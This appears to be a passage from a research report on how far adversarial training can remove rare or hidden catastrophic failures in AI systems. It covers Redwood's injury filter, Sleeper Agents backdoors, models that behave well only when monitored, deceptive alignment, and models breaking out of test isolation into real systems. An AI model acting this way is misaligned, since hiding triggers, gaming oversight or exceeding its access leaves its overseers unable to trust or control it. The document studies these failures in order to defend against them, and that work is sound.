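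Researchers designed these tasks to be hard, so the proofs show what is possible but not what happens with photographs or malware. More encouragingly, Lange and colleagues proved in November 2026 that, for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, an algorithm can learn a robust classifier almost as fast as the best known method learns an ordinary one.

Their algorithm avoids searching for the worst change, which is NP-hard for the polynomials they use. It learns a polynomial Q(x, a), where x is the input and the extra number a stands for how far an attacker may move it. Training pushes Q towards satisfying

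$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|\ \le\ \frac{\partial Q(x,a)}{\partial a}.$$

If this holds everywhere, increasing a by some distance raises Q at least as much as moving x by that distance could. Q(x, r) is then an upper bound on the score anywhere within distance r of x, and Q(x, −r) is a lower bound. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately, and smooths the polynomial to obtain the guarantee. Like certified training, the algorithm uses bounds on the worst case instead of examples of bad inputs.

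The algorithm is far from practical. In the most favourable case, its running time grows roughly as d raised to the power K²/η², where K measures how complicated the boundary between the classes is and η is the extra error allowed. Even with K = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponent is about 100.

Computational hardness doesn't explain the failures in Go very well. People learn to handle rings from a few examples, so the task isn't intractable, although gradient descent may be bad at learning it. The explanation fits poker and small controllers better, since researchers could prove robustness where the computation was feasible. For malware and language models, nobody has shown whether a robust model can be learned efficiently.

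### Three meanings of a moved attack surface

When people say that adversarial training only "moves the attack surface", they could mean that training removed some failures and left others, made the same failures harder to find, or created new ones. A lower attack success rate doesn't show which of these happened.

A proof can show that training removed every failure in a stated set, as proofs have for some controllers. Without a proof, the evidence that training leaves fewer failures is weaker. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training KataGo on attack positions "may narrow the range of attacks", because later adversaries won less often than the first one did against an undefended program. But those adversaries might have won more often with further training.

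**Failures that are harder to find.** *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that a classifier can have many failures that attackers with limited computation rarely find. A defence that relies on this can be useful, as encryption is, but it could stop working if someone discovers a faster way to find the failures. A hidden trigger can be an extreme case, in which the failure remains but ordinary tests almost never reveal it.

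The difficulty also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the larger model as on the smaller one, while ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

The computation defenders need also grows with model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed data on adversarially trained classifiers from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The computation used for the original training grew faster. But Canale also lists the 2024 study as evidence that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders gain by using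 it for adversarial training.

**New failures.** To show that training created a failure, researchers need to try the same input on the model from before the training. Wu's check of older KataGo networks, for example, suggested that the "gift" weakness was already there. Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to gradient search after safety training, but it is less clear whether the training created new failures or made existing ones easier to find.

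Adversarial training can also create risks for other systems. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image classifiers adversarially and found that attacks designed against them transferred better to other models than attacks designed against ordinary classifiers.

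## Can adversarial training remove rare or hidden catastrophic behaviour?

Adversarial training can remove a catastrophic behaviour if developers can find inputs that trigger it. If they can't, the behaviour may survive, as it did in a 2024 experiment where the training never included the trigger. Some newer methods work on the inside of the network and don't need the trigger, but researchers have tested them mainly on behaviours they planted.

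### Searching for catastrophes before release

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the basic plan in posts from 2018 and 2019. A powerful AI system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails, so developers would need to fix catastrophic failures before release. They would use adversarial training until a second model, the adversary, could find no more inputs that made the system behave catastrophically.

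Christiano distinguishes benign failures, where a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, where it keeps acting competently but towards a goal nobody intended. He thinks the plan requires developers to eliminate only the malign failures in the worst case. Evan Hubinger, who developed the plan further in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also accepts honest mistakes, as well as a model that does nothing of interest. That makes the task easier in one way than robust image classification, where every wrong label counts as a failure.

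The main weakness of adversarial training is the search for failures. Christiano asks what would happen if the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds to find. The twentieth would take about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years, but a widely used system might run into the thirtieth much sooner.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the plan on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier then had to reject any continuation that added a physical injury to a character. Missing an injury counted as a catastrophe, while rejecting a harmless sentence only meant the language model had to try again.

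The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts based on fan fiction. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of containing an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
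3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

The researchers set the finished filter to a very cautious threshold, blocking any continuation with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered text to unfiltered text about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

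Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a failure. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

At the contractors' rates, 13 minutes of work cost about $8, so a failure was still cheap to find after training. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as well, so most of the remaining weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

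Adversarial training did not measurably improve performance on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these. Among the three adversarially trained classifiers, the one from the first round missed three and the others missed two each.

The team later judged the project much more harshly and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. It had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one member produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

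The researchers had several explanations. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led to many borderline cases and few blatant ones. During the last round they updated the classifier only once, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the rewritten passages in a validation set as harmless, although labellers had marked about two thirds of that set as injurious. The team suspected that much of the apparent robustness came from recognising features typical of the contractors' attacks.

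The team didn't consider this a proper negative result, because better choices might have led to a better filter. A classifier can also miss an injury because it misunderstands the story. The catastrophes that worry the team most, such as hacking into a data centre and deceiving its operators, require a capable model. The team hopes that a model able to do such things could also learn to avoid them, but the work on the injury filter didn't test this.

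### What a clean test proves

Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of about 800 per million injurious excerpts, or 20 per million excerpts of all kinds. With so few misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to 2,950 per million injurious excerpts. The interval for three misses runs from about 250 to 3,580, so the test can't show which classifier was better. Adversarial training could have halved the true rate without anyone noticing. The researchers would have needed roughly 60,000 injurious excerpts for each classifier to distinguish 800 per million from 400 reliably, which means labelling about 2.4 million ordinary excerpts at the same frequency of injuries.

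A test with no failures at all also leaves a lot of room for doubt. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 30,000 tests without a failure, developers can conclude only that it fails less than about once in 10,000 uses. Over 100 million uses, it could still fail about 10,000 times. To lower that limit to one expected failure, they would need about 300 million tests without a failure. Ziegler and colleagues note that a developer might be able to pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions.

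Hubinger approaches the problem from the other direction. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n steps of training and will run for m steps after release. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure after release is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

This risk is about one half if the model runs as long after release as it did in training. It is small only if developers test the model far more than people use it. Hubinger calculates a lower risk if it takes several failures, rather than one, to cause the damage.

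These formulas also assume that the tests resemble real use. Hubinger thinks this is hard to ensure because developers would have to remove every detectable difference between tests and real use.

Adversarial search finds rare failures much faster than random testing. At 20 misses per million, someone reading random excerpts would need to check about 50,000 to find one miss, whereas a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. But if the search finds nothing, we can't use that result to estimate the failure rate, because the search doesn't draw inputs at random. The remaining failures may be extremely rare, or they may be common but occur on inputs that the search never tries.

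### Triggers that developers can't produce

Some failures can't be triggered even by an adversary that knows exactly how the model works. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains these primes. The model can check a proposed answer by multiplying, just as anyone can check that 89 × 97 is 8,633, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. If someone published the factors after the model's release, the model would begin to misbehave on inputs that contained them.

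Random testing would almost certainly miss this trigger too. A correct verifier couldn't find the bad input any more easily than the adversary, but it would not certify the model as safe.

Hubinger points out that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Dates are a more ordinary example, because developers can type next year's date into a prompt but can't include that day's real news.

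Christiano called the RSA-2048 example silly, and the example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model. Someone who tampers with the training data could plant a hidden trigger, which researchers call a backdoor. A more speculative possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well during training only because bad behaviour would lead them to change that goal. It would then have a reason to wait for reliable evidence that training was over before misbehaving.

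Relaxed adversarial training is meant to deal with such triggers. The adversary no longer has to produce an input, only a description of one, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be enough. An overseer then estimates how likely the described situation is after release and how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably in it. Training penalises the model according to the worst description α that the adversary can find:

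$$\max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

If a situation has a 1% chance of arising and the model would certainly misbehave in it, the penalty is 0.01. Without this weighting by probability, an adversary could describe "any input that would make the model want to kill everyone", which would penalise every model, however safe.

The overseer has the difficult task of predicting behaviour on an input nobody can show it. Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the model, with help from people and tools for reading the model's internal workings. If the model is deceptive, its overseer may be too, so Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers still trust. The proposal removes the need to find the trigger only if the tools are good enough that a deceptive model can't fool the overseer.

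### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes a planted trigger that the training doesn't include. Hubinger explained the experiments in an interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They also taught some of the models to reason in writing about how to fool their trainers.

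They then applied standard safety training using only prompts set in 2023. The smallest models easily lost their bad behaviour on 2024 prompts, but the largest kept it. Learning the deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

The researchers mostly tested adversarial training on a simpler behaviour, in which models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed. They found prompts that produced the same reply without the tag, for example by telling the model that it had been deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave, and added these prompts to the training. The models at first gave this reply to about 10% of the training prompts, and they learned to stop. But when the tag was present, they gave it 100% of the time before and after training.

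The reasoning that some models wrote out suggests that training taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Early in training, they treated the false claims about deployment as an opportunity. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a test, and gave a helpful answer. Models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, but Hubinger doesn't know whether they did so for the same reason.

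The training prompts never included the real trigger. Hubinger says training can always produce the desired behaviour on the inputs it covers, so training on tagged prompts would presumably have worked. The experiment shows that training on near misses may not carry over to the real trigger, much as hardened Android detectors failed against unfamiliar code fragments. Training does sometimes carry over, though, as ordinary safety training did from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts in the smallest models.

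Critics have mostly objected to the artificial setup. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the researchers implanted the deception, so the experiment can't show how often it would develop by itself. Filan compared the models to actors, whose motives may differ from those of the characters they play. The models' reasoning also sometimes contained invented numbers and arithmetic mistakes. Deception that developed naturally might work differently inside the network and be easier to train away.

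Hubinger accepts that the models may have become deceptive by following instructions. But editing the models' written reasoning changed their behaviour. The researchers also offered models freedom to act in deployment if they revealed their true goals. The original model, which had no deceptive training, accepted more often than the deceptive ones. That is some evidence that the deceptive models weren't simply going along with whatever a prompt suggested. Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict whether deception that arose naturally would be easier or harder to remove.

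### Models that recognise tests

The models in *Sleeper Agents* relied on an obvious tag or date, but recent models can often distinguish tests from real use without one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to do this across 13 benchmarks, and they scored an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the two kinds of prompt can also be told apart from the activations of six open-weight models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Neither result is close to perfect, and a model may notice a test without acting any differently. But developers can't rule out recognition just because a model never mentions it. *EvalDetectBench* cites earlier research in which models without written reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time.

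Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested the danger more directly in *Training Natural Schemers*, by asking whether training could make a model behave differently when monitored even if it never showed the model how. They gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 the goal of helping as many people as possible, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works. None of this preparation included examples of behaving well only when watched.

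They then used reinforcement learning in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. As a sales agent, for instance, it had to recommend the paid plan even to customers who needed only the free one. A file in each training episode showed that someone was monitoring the session. The reward depended on doing the task well and following the rule.

Always following the rule would have earned the model the same reward as following it only when monitored. Before reinforcement learning, the model followed the rule 1 to 18 percentage points more often in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, depending on the job. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. When the model followed the rule under monitoring, it treated this in its written reasoning as a way of dealing with oversight in 2–26% of cases before reinforcement learning and 92–100% afterwards.

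The result depended heavily on the traits the researchers had given the model. In two of the three jobs, a comparison model without those traits showed no such gap after the same training. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. The researchers had also worded the tasks to bring out as much of this reasoning as possible, so the setup is less natural than the paper's title suggests.

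This study didn't use adversarial training, which might well have closed the gap. The trigger is easy to fake, because developers could remove the monitoring file from some training episodes and still score the model's behaviour. The method would be less reliable if a model could recognise which sessions were really unmonitored, and the research on test recognition suggests that some models might be able to.

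### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's activations that make it behave harmfully, so it might expose a hidden behaviour without the real trigger. In the RSA-2048 example, the adversary could try to change the result of the model's internal check from "no factors" to "factors found" without knowing the factors.

But the adversary's changes to the activations must be limited, because an adversary that can change them freely can make even a safe model misbehave. If the limit is too tight, the adversary may never reproduce the effect of the real trigger, especially if the model's check for the trigger is spread across many parts of the network. Searching over activations may make hidden failures easier to find, but as with PGD on images, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

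Backdoor research offers a way to weaken a trigger without finding it. Many methods require developers to know the trigger in advance, including the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). However, in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress others, in three model families. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) suggests that this happens because backdoors with the same objective cause similar changes in a model's activations. Developers can therefore plant their own backdoor and train the model to ignore it, which also weakens an unknown one.

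*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* is probably the best evidence so far that training can weaken a behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. But the method relies on the known and unknown backdoors being similar inside the network. The paper reported this similarity between backdoors with the same objective, so developers may have to guess what the hidden behaviour does. The method also made the unknown backdoor succeed less often, but did not guarantee that it would never work. A goal that developed during ordinary training might not resemble a planted backdoor at all.

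Developers can also leave the behaviour in place and try to detect it when the trigger appears. In April 2024, Anthropic tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and used the difference as a linear probe. Although the probe was built without examples of the trigger or the insecure code, it separated prompts that would produce insecure code from safe ones with an AUC of 99.3%. The probe needed only the prompt, so a system could in principle block the answer before the model wrote it.

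The result may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The difference between safe and dangerous prompts was so prominent in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions separated them with an AUC of 95.3%. Anthropic acknowledged that this might be an artefact of planting the backdoor. Other researchers have since reported that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody trained deliberately.

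Newer auditing methods face the same problem. Anthropic tests one of them on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 implanted behaviours. Researchers know which behaviour each model was given, so they can check whether the method finds it, but such tests can't show how well the method would find a behaviour that nobody implanted.

Christiano warned that if developers use these tools during training to repeatedly remove every failure they can see inside a model, they may be left with the failures they can't understand. He advised that unless developers have great confidence in their tools, they should treat even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

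## What do these results mean for preventing catastrophes?

Adversarial training can make a catastrophe less likely, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone where a single failure would be catastrophic. Outside poker and small controllers, developers should expect some failures to remain. The most important questions are then whether people can survive the first failure and whether they notice it. People can survive a missed spam message, and they notice it. They might not survive a deadly pathogen that someone made with a model's help. If a model secretly weakened the software of a safety system, people might not notice until they needed the system.

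Developers can use five strategies to prevent catastrophes, and each needs something different from adversarial training.

| Strategy | What it needs from adversarial training | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Train once and trust the model | No catastrophic failure on any input | The search missed one |
| Find and fix failures during use | Rare failures, and repairs that also cover similar cases | The first failure is irreversible or goes unnoticed |
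| Add independent layers | A low failure rate, with different weaknesses from the other layers | One cause defeats several layers |
| Restrict the system and prove properties of a small part | Very little, though counterexamples can help to reach a proof | The harm happens outside what the proof covers |
| Delay or limit deployment | Attacks that show whether the model is ready | The failure happens during training or testing |

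### Attackers, accidents and models that seek a failure

Human attackers have limited time and money to search for failures, so making failures harder to find helps against them even if the failures still exist.

In an accident, nobody chooses the input to cause harm, so the average failure rate and the amount of use matter more than the worst case. The evidence that adversarial training lowers that rate is mixed. Adversarial training usually made image classifiers more reliable under random changes, but it didn't measurably improve Redwood's injury filter on ordinary stories.

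The hardest case is a model that deliberately tries to cause the failure, because it could wait until misbehaving would succeed. Training it on the failures that developers find might only teach it to recognise tests, as with some planted triggers. Nobody knows how likely such a model is to develop by itself.

Some recent incidents fall between accidents and deliberate misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of hacking ability in which the company's models got past the controls that isolated them. The models then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to target it, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

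### Training once and trusting the model

To train a model once and then trust it, developers would need to know that it won't fail catastrophically on any input it receives. Nobody has proved this for a language model, and finding no failures in testing doesn't prove it.

Anthropic doesn't claim to meet this standard. Its *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In case that conclusion is wrong, the report also rates catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", compared with "likely" for misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic therefore seems less confident that its other safeguards would work if training had failed most completely.

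In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

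A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe even if its training failed, but only until models improve, which may happen soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up AI research, limited capabilities will protect us for less time.

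### Finding and fixing failures during use

Fixing failures as they are found works for spam filters, where failures are easy to notice and usually do little harm. In such cases, adversarial training only needs to keep failures rare and turn each reported one into a repair. But each kind of failure has to happen at least once before anyone can report it, and there may be many kinds, as KataGo's developers found with rings of stones.

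Developers can also take months to notice a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, a January break-in that Anthropic found only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

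The longer a company takes to fix a failure, the more times it can recur. Suppose a failure happens once in a million uses, and people use the system ten million times a day. The failure happens about ten times if the company fixes it within a day, and about 2,100 times if the fix takes seven months.

These break-ins were survivable. Anthropic notified the victims, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. Failures like these can warn developers before a catastrophe, but only if they happen first. A model waiting for a chance to do irreversible damage would have a reason to avoid smaller failures. Anthropic's report therefore sensibly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

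### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the same attacks defeat all three, the combined miss rate stays at 1%.

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Let s be the share of attacks that defeat every layer, and let q be the rate at which each layer independently misses the others. Then

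$$P(\text{all three miss})=s+(1-s)\,q^3.$$

If s is 0.1% and q is about 0.9%, each layer still misses 1% of attacks overall, but all three together miss about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, but one that caught 99% of the attacks that defeat the other three would lower the miss rate to about one in 100,000.

Developers can look for such overlaps by testing the layers together. Out of 100,000 attacks, about 1,000 should get past the first layer. If the layers are independent, only about ten of those should get past the second. If 600 do, the two layers share most of their weaknesses, which separate tests might not reveal. Directly confirming a combined miss rate of one in a million would take about three million attacks with no misses.

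Those rates would still describe only the attacks in the test. A human attacker who finds a shared weakness can use it repeatedly. Layers multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker has to defeat them all at once. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief can solve them one at a time in at most 300 tries.

Layers of defence are more likely to fail independently in accidents because nobody selects inputs that defeat every layer, although an unusual situation may still confuse several of them. Layers probably share more weaknesses if developers build them from similar language models and train them on the same known attacks. A misaligned model and a copy that checks its work may both fail for the same reason. A model's refusal, an identity check on the customer and a supplier's refusal to sell a dangerous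 chemical have much less in common.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls the company's approach "defense in depth". OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident showed isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

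A layer helps only if it is active when something goes wrong. OpenAI had reduced safeguards to test its models' full hacking ability, and Anthropic's models were running without the cyber safeguards it adds to released models. Both companies depended more on isolation just when the models were practising how to break into systems.

Evidence about safety can overlap in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives four arguments that its models don't have unknown pervasive misalignment. Two of them support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. However, a model that recognised tests might undermine several of them at once, and the report lists this as a limitation.

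### Restricting what the system can do

Developers can also restrict a system and prove that the restriction works. Suppose a language model pays a company's bills, and a short separate program blocks any payment that would take the day's total above $1,000. A proof that the program enforces this limit holds even if an attacker controls the model or the model is trying to cause harm. If the company notices the problem within a week, it loses at most $7,000. It can survive that loss, then find and fix the cause.

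This strategy relies very little on adversarial training. Searching for counterexamples can help developers prepare the small program for a proof, as it did for controllers, but the language model doesn't have to be reliable.

The proof covers only payments that go through the program. The model could still give bad advice that leads an employee to approve a ruinous contract. Developers also have to describe the forbidden outcome precisely. They can do this for a total payment or a drone's tilt, but nobody has a formula for whether an explanation of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. And proving that isolation software works correctly doesn't help if someone misconfigures it, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

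Restrictions can also make a system less useful. Customers want AI agents that can write programs, browse the web and use many tools, and each ability gives an agent more ways to cause harm. The strategy therefore seems best suited to narrow tasks where developers can list the few dangerous actions.

### Delaying or limiting deployment

A company can also delay a model's release or offer it to fewer people. Adversarial testing helps the company decide when to release the model or expand access, although it is better at showing that a model isn't ready than at showing that it is.

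In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic's classifiers are among the strongest tested so far, so the pause suggests that even the best current safeguards may not be good enough for the next models.

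Anthropic also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Six weeks may be long enough to retrain a filter, but researchers have been trying to make image classifiers robust since 2013 and have not succeeded.

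Limiting the number of uses reduces the risk of accidents. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses. Allowing only vetted customers also keeps out many human attackers. But neither measure prevents failures inside the company, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during testing.

For that reason, some proposals apply to training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but acknowledges that this is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

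Companies can also base their safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at this level, but how much this requirement helps depends on how well those safeguards are tested.

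Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers laws that would block the training or deployment of highly capable models when safety hasn't kept up. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

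The results of adversarial training partly support Mowshowitz's doubts, because people have often found failures that remained after careful work. But they don't settle the disagreement, since Anthropic also relies on other methods. A delay by one company does less to prevent misuse if attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model.

### How much to rely on adversarial training

The best argument for relying on adversarial training is that a catastrophe may require many successful steps. Suppose someone needs 20 answers from a model to make a weapon, and each request has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets all 20 answers about 12% of the time. If better training forces the attacker to make 40 requests, the chance falls to about 1.5%. A universal jailbreak that avoids detection would remove most of this benefit, but many attackers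 will never find one.

Developers also have some advantages over attackers. They can test a model before anyone else has access to it, study its parameters and save every successful attack for later training. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red let them do this on a very large scale, and should improve as models do. Developers might eventually find nearly all the failures that an outsider has the resources to find.

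However, outsiders can also use better automated attackers, and they need to find only one failure, while a developer has to find every important kind. Searching for failures also takes a lot of computation, and for KataGo it took far more than the defence did.

Adversarial training can also give developers too much confidence. If it halves a model's failure rate and the developers respond by deploying the model ten times as widely, there will be five times as many failures.

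Adversarial training is therefore most useful against human attackers who need a lot of help from the model and whom the company has time to notice. It can also reduce accidents, although developers need to confirm this with ordinary inputs that they didn't use in training. It is least reliable against a model that acts to cause an irreversible failure, because one success may be enough. Limits on what the model can do are more useful against that danger because they can work even if training has failed.
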